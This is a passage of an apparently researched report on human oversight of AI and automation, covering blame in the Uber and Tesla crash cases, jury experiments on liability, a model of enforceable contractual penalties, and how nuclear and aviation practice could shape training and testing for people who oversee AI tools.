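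Elish doesn't claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error that suggested it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer, and the patients' pain had been the technician's only sign of a malfunction. Elish infers that operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, widely reported accident in which they seemed able to do something.

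Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern and studied mainly American press coverage, so her work can't show how often operators take undue blame. She also leaves legal liability aside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to current AI. In its example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't have, and the nurse whose job was to catch the error gets the blame.

### The operator in the Uber crash

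Prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber test car with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber itself, which quickly settled with the victim's family.

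The car warned her only 0.2 seconds before impact, which fits Elish's description, but her job was to watch the road whether or not it warned her. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Over the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show.

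The research on vigilance described earlier explains why a person's attention drifts after half an hour with nothing to do. It doesn't explain why she put the phone there before the drive began. At that point she knew what her job was, had completed three weeks of training and had full control over where the phone went. (Her lawyers gave a different account, in which the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a company phone. If so, Uber's own software distracted her, and its share of the blame is larger.)

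Uber can be at fault even if the safety driver was too. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The Volvo system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

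Uber's software could also have braked, but its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it would only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed its response for one second, leaving the operator to act. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. A camera filmed each operator, but the company rarely reviewed the videos.

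The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

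The prosecutor told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only." This was true, but having only one task was also what was wrong with the job. The operator's guilt does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Her conviction was arguably fair. The case is a moral crumple zone at least partly because she alone was held criminally responsible.

### Benavides v. Tesla

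A civil jury, unlike a criminal court, can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

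The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that were largely undisputed before the trial, many of which favour Tesla. The driver had pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on that road. He admitted that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. In the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

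Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In the three months he had owned the car, the driver had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system locks out someone who keeps ignoring its reminders to pay attention. He had found he could often get Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and then into drive. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use.

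According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective, partly because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver settled separately. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

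Tesla appealed, and in July four business groups backed it in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that Florida law judges a 2019 car by 2019 standards, and that no car then on sale would have prevented this crash. They say consumers did not expect a car to watch them with a camera or to refuse to run Autopilot on certain roads. They add that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have made the car brake for things that weren't there. They also argue that makers will add no safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding three more.

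The plaintiffs answered that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety, according to a September report (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A reversal could remove only the punitive damages or all of Tesla's liability.

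The business groups' argument about 2019 technology is serious when applied to cameras and brakes. It is weaker for the strikeouts, because Tesla was already counting them and could have made the lockout longer without new sensors. But nobody can be sure that a lockout would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that the driver might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it.

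In both the Uber and the Tesla crash, the answer changes with the period one examines.

| Period | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Last seconds | The operator looked down from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | The driver reached for his phone |
| Earlier in the trip | The operator spent a third of the drive looking down, and nobody was checking | The driver had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings |
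| Previous months | Uber removed the second operator and rarely reviewed its videos | Tesla recorded the strikeouts and let the driver carry on |

Someone who looks only at the last few seconds will nearly always blame the person at the controls. Looking further back brings in the company and then the regulator, until so many people are involved that each seems to have contributed little. A reasonable rule is to go back, for each party, to the last point when it had good reason to expect trouble and could have prevented it without undue burden. For the Uber operator, that was when she put the phone in view. For Uber, it was probably when the company decided to put one person in each car without checking whether that person was watching the road.

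### How ordinary people assign blame

Jurors decide many such cases, and experiments suggest they don't treat people and machines alike. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports how participants judged fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they blamed a human who had made the same error. The researchers warned that if juries set the standards for such cars, faulty automation could receive too little blame. The Tesla jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but one verdict isn't enough to tell whether this bias affected the decision.

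Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, ran an experiment much like the CT example. They gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The accounts differed only in their details about AI. Participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

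| What the account said about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct flag fared much worse than one who had no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist fared slightly better than with no AI, but with only about 130 people per group, that six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The participants read a short summary and didn't hear experts or deliberate, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts.

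The figures matter for the CT tool because half its flags are wrong in the invented example, and each flag the radiologist dismisses leaves a record that a lawyer could later use. Agreeing with the tool is legally safer for the radiologist, whether or not it is better for the patient. Telling jurors how often the flags are wrong removed the disadvantage of disagreeing with the tool in the bleed case, but did much less in the cancer case. A hospital that wants its radiologists to overrule the tool should keep evidence of the tool's error rates at the time of each reading.

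Overseers also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment described earlier, participants without a meaningful choice saw less of a link between themselves and a crash, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. This is roughly how overseers would experience a responsibility gap, since they no longer felt some of the responsibility but didn't assign it to anyone else.

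### How large a penalty can usefully be

Penalties can also give people and companies a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a company sells the hospital a reading service in which AI drafts each report and a radiologist checks it. The hospital can't tell whether the radiologist can catch the AI's errors. But the company could promise to pay heavily for every missed bleed, which only a company with capable radiologists could afford to do.

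Bauer has built a mathematical model of how large a promise of this kind courts would enforce. It covers contracts between companies and their clients, not fines for individual overseers. If the client can prove only 85% of failures, the payment must be at least 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times the loss for the client to break even on average. Human checkers who rely on the same underlying AI model as the system they check miss the same errors, which makes failures harder to prove and increases the payment needed.

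Courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the client's loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, English courts refuse only if the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer assumes that courts would count keeping capable humans behind the AI as such an interest, but only if the promise is large enough to distinguish good companies from bad ones. This makes the law circular, because what courts enforce depends on whether the promises work, which depends in turn on what companies expect courts to enforce.

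Let m be the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce, and F(m) the share of cases in which a promise of that size works. For England, Bauer sets the highest multiple at 4, and the expectation then moves towards

1 + 3F(m)

If the market expectation is a multiple of 2, promises work in about 46% of cases, so the expectation moves towards 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38 and keeps rising until it reaches 4. If it is 1.5, promises work in under 1% of cases, and the expectation falls until it reaches 1, which is plain compensation. The expectation rises if it starts above 1.77 and falls if it starts below. At plain compensation, no promise works, no court sees an interest to protect, and the law does not change.

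A company also can't credibly promise more than it and its insurers could pay. If insurers withdraw cover and the most that companies can pay stays below 1.77 times the loss for long enough, the expectation falls below the dividing line and doesn't recover when the insurance returns. In the model, this takes three periods if companies can pay at most 1.5 times the loss, while a withdrawal of one period does no lasting harm.

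Bauer verified the core of the mathematics with a proof checker, so the weak points are the assumptions. As far as Bauer knows, no court has yet accepted human fallback as a legitimate interest. The numbers come from legal sources and a companion model, not from data on contracts. If courts that recognised the interest enforced only the multiple the market already expected, rather than the full amount in the contract, the higher level could not sustain itself. American law doesn't recognise this kind of interest, so there the model always ends at compensation. The parties can also avoid much of the problem by making the staffing and skills they want contractual duties.

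The model's logic is a reason not to rely on penalties for individuals. A radiologist with $500,000 in savings can pay only a twentieth of a $10 million claim. Threatening a penalty larger than those savings makes no financial difference to the radiologist, and nothing the radiologist promises can reassure the hospital's patients. The company can pay more, and it also decides how many radiologists to hire and how long they get for each scan.

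There is still a good case for strict personal accountability. The driver or radiologist may be the only person who can prevent the harm at the last moment. A rule that makes one named person answerable, as the rule for pilots does, is easy to understand and usually gives that person matching authority. It also avoids what Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a failure that each can blame the others. And a victim's family may reasonably want to hear from a person rather than a legal department.

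These arguments apply to what people choose to do, not to what they are unable to do. The threat of prosecution can persuade an operator to leave her phone in her bag, but it can't make anyone detect every rare bleed among the unflagged scans, at four minutes a scan, on every shift for a year. Blaming people for failing at a task that most competent colleagues would also fail at punishes them without making patients safer, and may discourage them from reporting mistakes (discussed further in the section on safety culture). A later section covers the evidence on whether accountability makes people check more carefully when they can.

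### What an investigator needs to know

To tell whether the person made a bad choice or faced an impossible task, an investigator has to establish what the AI showed, what the person saw, how long they had to respond and whether they could have acted. The table lists the evidence that answered these questions in the two crashes, and the evidence that might answer them in the hospital.

| Question | Tempe | Key Largo | A bleed missed on a CT scan |
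|---|---|---|---|
| What did the AI show? | Uber's log of each classification and warning | Tesla's "collision snapshot", a record of what the cameras detected | The flag, the probability and the software version |
| What did the person see? | A camera facing the operator, phone records and a visit to the site at night | The driver's emergency call and testimony | Which images the radiologist opened, and whether the tool's output was on the screen |
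| How long did they have? | 5.6 seconds from the car's first detection, 0.2 from its warning | About 11 seconds of clear view at 62 mph | Minutes spent on the scan, and the number waiting |
| Could they have acted? | Yes, if attentive, according to the NTSB | Yes, by his own admission | Whether they could override the tool, take longer or call a colleague |

Records of an accident can mislead people about what the operator could have seen. NTSB investigators who went to the road at the same hour as the Uber crash found that visibility was considerably better than in the car's video. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time. A hospital could also misjudge what a radiologist could have seen if it reviewed a missed bleed on a better monitor than the radiologist had used, or if the reviewers already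 knew that there was a bleed to find.

The length of the record also matters. The Volvo's standard control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. An investigator with only that data would have seen a distracted operator and no trace of Uber's earlier decisions. The NTSB could criticise Uber because it also had the company's staffing history and safety policies, and video of the whole trip. For the CT tool, an investigator would want the radiologist's workload over the preceding weeks, the hospital's figures on missed bleeds and any warnings the safety officer had sent to management.

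Someone other than the maker must also be able to get the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, within moments of the Key Largo crash, the car uploaded its collision snapshot to Tesla and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the data. In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found what they needed in a copy of the data from the car's computer. Tesla then said the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

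Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. It showed that the car had detected the SUV from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that a driver watching the road would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. The figures support both claims. They also suggest that a warning at the moment of detection might have come too late, since drivers in the experiments described earlier took 2.7 seconds on average to respond.

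The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and he couldn't extract the same data from a crash today. A hospital whose CT logs exist only on the vendor's servers would depend on the vendor in the same way, so it would do better to keep its own copy.

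## What overseers need to learn and how they are trained

An investigator with good logs can also ask whether anyone taught the radiologist to catch the kind of error that killed the patient. The vendor's course probably covered how the CT tool works and where its flags appear, but it may not have included any scans that the tool got wrong.

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a set standard. Attending a course doesn't demonstrate that ability, and competence with one AI system doesn't transfer easily to another. A radiologist who has learned which bleeds a CT tool tends to miss would still have to learn what a chest X-ray tool tends to miss.

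### General literacy and competence with one system

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a brief by the think tank Interface on how to apply Article 4 of the AI Act, separates general knowledge from competence with a particular system. It sorts people into three tiers by how they work with AI, regardless of job title or seniority. Each tier includes the ones below it.

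| Tier | Who is in it | What they learn | What the organisation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everyone who works for the organisation, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, the common risks and whom to tell about a problem | Awareness training or an equivalent |
| L1 | People who have to use AI in their jobs | What their systems can do, how they fail, how to check outputs and when to escalate | Training on each system, with written reasons that link it to roles and risks |
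| L2 | People who operate or oversee a high-risk system | How to monitor it, recognise malfunction, drift and bias, and intervene | An assessment of competence and a formal assignment, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

A hospital receptionist would be in L0, a doctor who drafts letters with a chatbot in L1, and the radiologist in L2.

The framework takes the term "high-risk" from the AI Act, which leaves most aircraft, trains and cars to other laws. An organisation that applied the label strictly could put an air traffic controller in L1. Using L2 wherever a wrong output could kill someone would be safer.

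L2 also requires an assessment but doesn't define a pass. Interface cites a 2024 review which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were meant for students and the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic checks. It advises against certifying AI literacy yet, because a certificate could become a formality. This is sensible advice for general literacy, but a hospital can test radiologists on the CT tool without waiting for a validated scale, by using old scans for which it knows the right answer.

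### Five things an overseer must be able to do

In a hypothetical nuclear power plant, heat from the reactor boils water in a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. Pumps replace the water, and the reactor shuts down automatically if the water level falls too far. The plant installs an AI tool that reads several hundred sensors and recommends changes to the water flow. An operator in the control room decides on and makes every change, so the tool is at Level 1B on EASA's scale.

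To oversee this tool, the operator must be able to:

- **Do the job without it.** The operator can keep the water level steady by hand during start-up, normal running and a fault.
- **Recognise its limits and typical failures.** When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the pressure drops and bubbles in the water expand. The level then rises for a short time, even though the generator is losing water. A tool that learned mostly from months of steady running might recommend less water when the generator needs more.
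- **Check an output independently.** The operator can compare the water going in with the steam coming out. If 500 kg goes in every second and 520 kg comes out, the generator is losing 1.2 tonnes a minute, whatever the level reading shows.
- **Override it.** The operator can reject a recommendation, and can disconnect the tool without losing alarms that appear on the same screen.
- **Know when to escalate.** One odd recommendation may only need a note in the log, but a second one during the same shift should go to the supervisor, who can suspend the tool.

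The radiologist needs the same abilities, but checks independently by reading the scan. A vendor's course is unlikely to teach independent checking, because the vendor is selling a product that reduces the need for it. The vendor may know most about how the product fails, but a new product has a short history of failures, so the plant or hospital will have to add examples of its own.

### Building a programme

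Nuclear plants use the systematic approach to training. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of a Graded Approach* (2025), the industry promoted it after the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misjudged how much water was in the reactor. US regulations (eCFR) define it by five elements: analysing the job, deriving learning objectives from that analysis, designing and delivering training to meet those objectives, testing trainees as they train, and revising the training based on how they then perform at work.

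*Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft manual that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for its reviewers in July 2026, describes the steps in detail. It isn't binding and doesn't specifically cover AI tools, but most of it applies to them.

Trainers first ask whether staff need training. The need can arise from a change to the plant's design, a new procedure, poor performance or a lesson from operating experience. If people are performing badly, trainers have to find out why first, because the cause may be faulty equipment or a poor procedure. For example, if operators accept the tool's wrong recommendations because the screen showing water and steam flows is behind them, the plant should move the screen instead of training the operators.

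Operators, supervisors and trainers then list the tasks in the job. The NRC wants each task to have one verb, one object, a clear beginning and end, and a result that someone can observe. These criteria are hard to apply to work with automated systems, because so much of it is watching and judging. The manual suggests entries such as monitoring a system's operation, operating it in manual mode and interpreting its output. It also discourages plants from reusing task lists written for older reactor designs. A list written before the AI tool was introduced would have no entry for rejecting the tool's recommendation.

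The group usually decides which tasks need formal training by rating each task's difficulty, importance and frequency. An operator might accept dozens of correct recommendations in a shift and need little training to do so. Rejecting a wrong one while the water level appears to be rising is difficult and important, and may come up only once in several years, so it needs both initial training and regular practice.

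For each of these tasks, the group writes down the starting conditions, the critical steps, the knowledge and skills required, and the standard for doing it properly. The NRC warns that experts find it hard to notice what is missing and advises including too much detail at first. An operator with 20 years' experience may compare the two flows out of habit and never mention it to the trainers.

The trainers turn the results into objectives, each with an action, conditions and a standard. One for the AI tool might read: "When the plant is at full power, steam demand rises suddenly and the tool recommends less water, reject the recommendation, take manual control within four minutes, and keep the water level within five percentage points of its target." Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias would not work as an objective, because an instructor can't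 observe awareness.

Trainers also plan the test before they write the lessons, and the test has to require the action named in the objective. If the objective is to control a flow by hand, the NRC expects the trainee to control it, not just set it up or monitor it. By the same reasoning, a multiple-choice question about automation bias can't show whether someone will reject bad advice.

After the lessons and exercises, the operator works beside an experienced colleague for a while. EASA's 2024 guidance calls for such mentoring to confirm that new skills lead to safe performance on the job. The plant then compares what happens in the control room with the training's goals. If the tool starts making a new kind of error, the plant repeats the analysis.

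Airlines use a related method, evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization set out in a 2013 manual. In traditional refresher training, pilots repeat a largely fixed list of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure on take-off. Evidence-based training draws its scenarios from accidents, incidents and flight data. Instructors first watch the crew handle a realistic flight, then concentrate on what the crew did badly. Pilots cannot rehearse every malfunction, so the method groups malfunctions by what they demand of the crew, such as immediate action, and pilots practise examples from each group.

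This grouping suits AI well because nobody can list a learned system's errors in advance. The nuclear plant could group these errors by what the operator faces: the tool gives no warning of a problem, gives wrong advice with high confidence, gives correct advice too late, or displays old data as if it were current. An operator who has practised two examples from each group is more likely to recognise a third, although the next error may not resemble any of them.

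The systematic approach to training can turn into paperwork. The IAEA acknowledges that people came to see it as a tool for regulatory compliance. NRC reviewers give each element a score of 0 or 1, based partly on whether the right procedures and approval records exist. They must also judge whether the results are accurate, but a reviewer who doesn't know how an AI tool fails will struggle to notice if the training covers the wrong failures.

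The full process is also too expensive for most hospitals to use for every piece of software. The IAEA recommends matching the effort to the risk and complexity of the job, without using this as an excuse to skip a requirement. A hospital might do a full task analysis for the CT tool and spend an afternoon on the software that books appointments.

### Practising with a tool that is wrong

Simulators let people practise responding to failures that would be too dangerous to create in a working plant. A US rule on reactor operators, the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, requires a simulator realistic enough for people to learn and demonstrate the skills they need. The simulator's physics must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. The plant must test the simulator throughout the simulator's life, and promptly correct any differences from the real plant or justify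 leaving them.

An AI tool makes simulator training harder. It was trained on data from real sensors, which are noisy and sometimes drift, and it may behave differently on a simulator's cleaner data. Instructors may therefore have to script its recommendations, preferably by copying errors from the plant's own records. The simulator's screen should look exactly like the one in the control room.

The most direct way to practise oversight is to look for planted errors. According to a column in Business Standard, some organisations put managers through scenarios in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. For example, a clinician may get a false alert, or a loan officer may get a misleading risk rating. Participants have to identify the problem, justify their intervention and document their reasoning. The column doesn't name the organisations, so it gives little idea of how common the practice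 is.

An exercise with planted errors should also include plenty of correct outputs, or trainees will learn to reject everything. The errors should include silent failures, where the tool misses a problem and gives no alert, as well as bad advice. The CT tool's most dangerous error is failing to flag a scan that needs attention, and an exercise with only false flags would teach radiologists to distrust flags when they should be more wary of unflagged scans. Some sessions should contain no errors, so that trainees don't keep searching until they find one.

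Practice with the AI switched off preserves the skills that people need when it fails. EASA expects a company seeking approval for an AI system to assess the risk of deskilling, provide training and practice in a controlled environment, and then test whether people's skills are still adequate. These measures should be stricter at Level 2B, where people and AI collaborate, than at Level 2A.

A hospital could switch the CT tool off for one shift a month, so that radiologists again found two or three bleeds unaided, but the patients on that shift would lose whatever protection the tool offers. Practising on old scans avoids this risk. A set of 50 scans with ten bleeds also gives more practice in less time, though the radiologist will soon realise that bleeds are unusually common and search harder than on a normal night. A mixture is probably best, with some sets containing many bleeds, for learning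 to recognise difficult ones, and others containing a realistic number, for practising patience.

A timed takeover drill tests whether the operator can act soon enough. The instructor waits until the trainee is busy, perhaps on the phone, then makes the AI tool fail without warning. Timing should start when the fault begins rather than at the first alarm, because a tool that gives bad advice may never raise one.

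The time limit has to be based on how quickly events unfold at the plant. If the reactor would shut down six minutes after the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and a correction takes two minutes to have an effect, the operator has four minutes to notice, check and act. The first attempt is the most informative, since drivers in the experiments described earlier took control about a second faster on their second try. If most operators still need five minutes after good training, the plant has to redesign the tool or the task.

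Other mistakes happen between people. Airlines teach crew resource management, which covers how crews use equipment and procedures, work together and speak up. EASA has proposed an equivalent for AI, "human-AI resource management", and tells designers to guard against errors such as confusion over who does which task. When AI replaces a member of a team, EASA wants the procedures reviewed so that cross-checks work at least as well as they did with two people.

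In a drill at the nuclear plant, one operator could read the tool's recommendation aloud while a second, who hasn't seen the tool's screen, compares the two flows. An instructor plays a supervisor who points out that the tool has been right all week and tells the operators to proceed. The second operator has to state the conflicting reading, propose a different action and, if the supervisor still insists, phone the next person up, which also tests whether that person answers.

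### Passing, authorisation and refreshers

A final assessment for the nuclear plant might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real plant would derive its own from its task analysis.

| Ability | Exercise | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job without the tool | Start-up and a pump fault in the simulator, with the tool off | The water level stays within five percentage points of its target |
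| Recognise its limits | Twelve plant situations, some unlike the tool's training data | The operator identifies every situation in which the tool is unreliable |
| Check an output | Fifty recommendations, ten of them wrong | The operator rejects at least nine wrong ones and no more than two correct ones |
| Override it | An unannounced failure while the operator is busy | The operator takes manual control within four minutes on the first attempt |
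| Escalate | A supervisor who insists on a wrong recommendation | The operator states the conflicting evidence and contacts the next person up |

A test with ten planted errors is much better than a shorter one at telling good overseers from weak ones. Leaving aside the correct recommendations, suppose a good overseer catches 90% of errors and a weak one catches 60%. If the test has three errors and the overseer must catch them all, the good overseer passes 73% of the time and the weak one 22%. With ten errors and one miss allowed, the good overseer passes 74% of the time and the weak one 5%.

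Retakes weaken both tests. If extra training made no difference, a weak operator with three attempts would pass the short test 52% of the time and the long one 13%. The plant should therefore check that the extra training has made a difference before offering a retake. It could also spread the ten errors over several sessions, because an operator who sees one wrong recommendation in every five will be far more suspicious than usual.

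An operator who passes should be authorised to oversee a named version of a system under set conditions. The hospital's authorisation might cover version 4 of the CT tool, for adult patients, on two models of scanner. A radiologist with this authorisation wouldn't automatically be allowed to oversee version 5, and a locum who had used a rival product elsewhere would have to take the test. The NRC allows nuclear plants to exempt people from parts of a training programme, but only with objective criteria and a justification. A hospital could similarly give the locum credit for skills they can prove.

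Under the US rule in the eCFR, nuclear operators must take a full requalification examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or doesn't complete it comes off licensed duties until they have finished any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The plant must also have a proficiency programme to make sure operators perform their functions often enough, with steps to restore proficiency if it lapses.

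Interface recommends a review at least once a year for its top tier. Neither document offers evidence that its interval is right for overseeing AI. A hospital could find a suitable interval by retesting different radiologists after 3, 6 and 12 months and seeing when their scores start to drop.

A software update can immediately make an authorisation out of date. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that, for now, systems in certified environments may not continue learning while in operation, and that updates must go through a controlled and documented process. Under these rules, trainers can at least know when the system has changed.

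To decide who needs retraining, the plant can use the NRC's method for design changes, which compares the change with the task list to see whether it creates a new task or alters the conditions, standards, steps or skills of an existing one. If an update only moves a button, a short notice might be enough. But if the new version corrects a failure in handling sudden changes in steam demand and does worse during start-up, operators who learned to expect the old failure will distrust the system at the wrong time. They should practise dealing with the new failure before the plant switches over.

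Retraining operators after every update takes a lot of time when updates are frequent. If 30 operators each need half a day of retraining every month, the plant loses 180 working days a year. Accepting only two updates a year would reduce the loss to 30 days, but the plant would then run for months with errors the vendor has already fixed.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists assessing trainees' performance among the practical uses of AI in aviation. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that heads of training at an industry event wanted AI to support instructors and evaluators without replacing them. They feared "cognitive erosion", a loss of the ability to think critically without AI, and asked for a logbook of what the AI did and when. Their caution seems especially justified for tests of oversight, because if the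 AI marking the test has the same blind spots as the AI being overseen, it could fail an operator for a correct judgment.

### What EASA expects of aviation

EASA's guidance divides responsibility for training between the company that seeks approval for an AI system and the organisations that use it. The applicant compares past working practice with what the new system requires, identifies any new skills staff need and fills the gaps in training. Organisations define the competencies their staff need and adapt the syllabus. Those that operate AI systems should also make sure licences and certificates take account of AI.

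The split makes sense because the developer understands the system and the airline understands its crews. But each could assume that the other has dealt with deskilling, particularly if an airline buys a system years after its approval. EASA also doesn't define an "adequate" level of proficiency, much as the AI Act doesn't define "necessary competence".

None of this is binding. The guidance dates from March 2024. The requirements proposed in 2025 respond to the AI Act's rules on designing high-risk systems, as EASA's conference paper explains, not to the Act's duty to appoint competent overseers. Halldale reports that a second proposal will connect the new requirements to existing aviation rules. Whether a pilot must one day prove that they can oversee a particular AI system depends largely on what EASA puts into those rules.

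In its guidance, EASA also calls for awareness training for staff at all levels, including top management, and for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. The topics include basic AI concepts, human factors, safety management and information security.

### Executives, buyers, maintainers and inspectors

Awareness training is only a start, because some of these people make decisions that the overseer can't undo. Interface puts both buying and overseeing a high-risk tool in its top tier. NRC rules already require systematic training for several groups of nuclear plant staff besides licensed operators, including maintenance technicians. The table gives suggestions for what four groups should be able to ask and do.

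| Role | Questions to ask | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who signs off the risk | How many errors get past the tool and its overseers together? Could we run safely tonight without it? | Refuse or limit approval, and pay for the staff that the fallback plan requires |
| Buyer | Where did the vendor test it, and on what cases? How will we hear about updates? | Recalculate the vendor's figures for local conditions, and write access to logs and notice of updates into the contract |
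| Maintainer | Will this repair change the data that the tool receives? Which version is running? | Restore an earlier version, disconnect the tool safely and test it after changing a sensor |
| Safety inspector | What was the tool's last serious error, and who caught it? | Judge an exercise, and trace an error back to the training that should have covered it |

A buyer has to be able to see through an impressive number. In the invented figures used earlier, the CT tool is right about 1,900 of 2,000 scans, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. But a program that never flagged anything would also be right about 1,900 scans, because only 100 show a bleed. A buyer who knows this will ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. (Buyers increasingly use AI themselves. Business Standard gives the example of a procurement manager who learns to verify an AI assistant's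 supplier recommendations and spot invented information.)

Executives can practise with planted errors too. A trainer could give them a safety case with a serious flaw, such as accuracy figures from a hospital with much younger patients, or a plan for outages that relies on three radiologists when the night shift has one. An executive who approves it learns from the mistake without putting patients at risk. Executives need to recognise when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which doesn't require knowing how the model works, and they need to be willing to delay a project they have already announced.

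Maintainers can change an AI system's behaviour without modifying the AI itself. If a technician at the nuclear plant replaces a level sensor with a newer model that responds faster, the operators may notice only that the reading changes slightly faster, but the AI tool now receives data unlike anything in its training set. The technician needs to know which sensors feed the tool and whom to tell before replacing one. The same applies to a hospital engineer who changes a scanner's settings.

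Inspectors need enough knowledge to check more than certificates. Under the NRC's manual, they interview trainees, supervisors and training staff, ask for recent examples and, where useful, ask people who do the job technical questions. An inspector at the hospital could ask a radiologist to name two kinds of bleed that the tool often misses, then watch them read a few scans with planted errors. EASA suggests asking how an applicant has dealt with alerts, overrides and training, and what documents, test evidence and audit access the authority needs.

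Regulators therefore have to train their own staff. The IAEA's case studies include a programme for the Spanish nuclear regulator and one for certifying inspectors in South Korea. Few inspectors will know machine learning, human factors and the work of a control room equally well, so EASA advises aviation authorities to set up a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors.

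## Whether training and accountability make people check better

There is much more advice on training people to check AI than measurement of whether that training works. For example, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice. The experiments that tested this idea most directly are more than 15 years old, and most participants were engineering students in Berlin looking after a simulated spacecraft.

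### Seeing the aid fail during training

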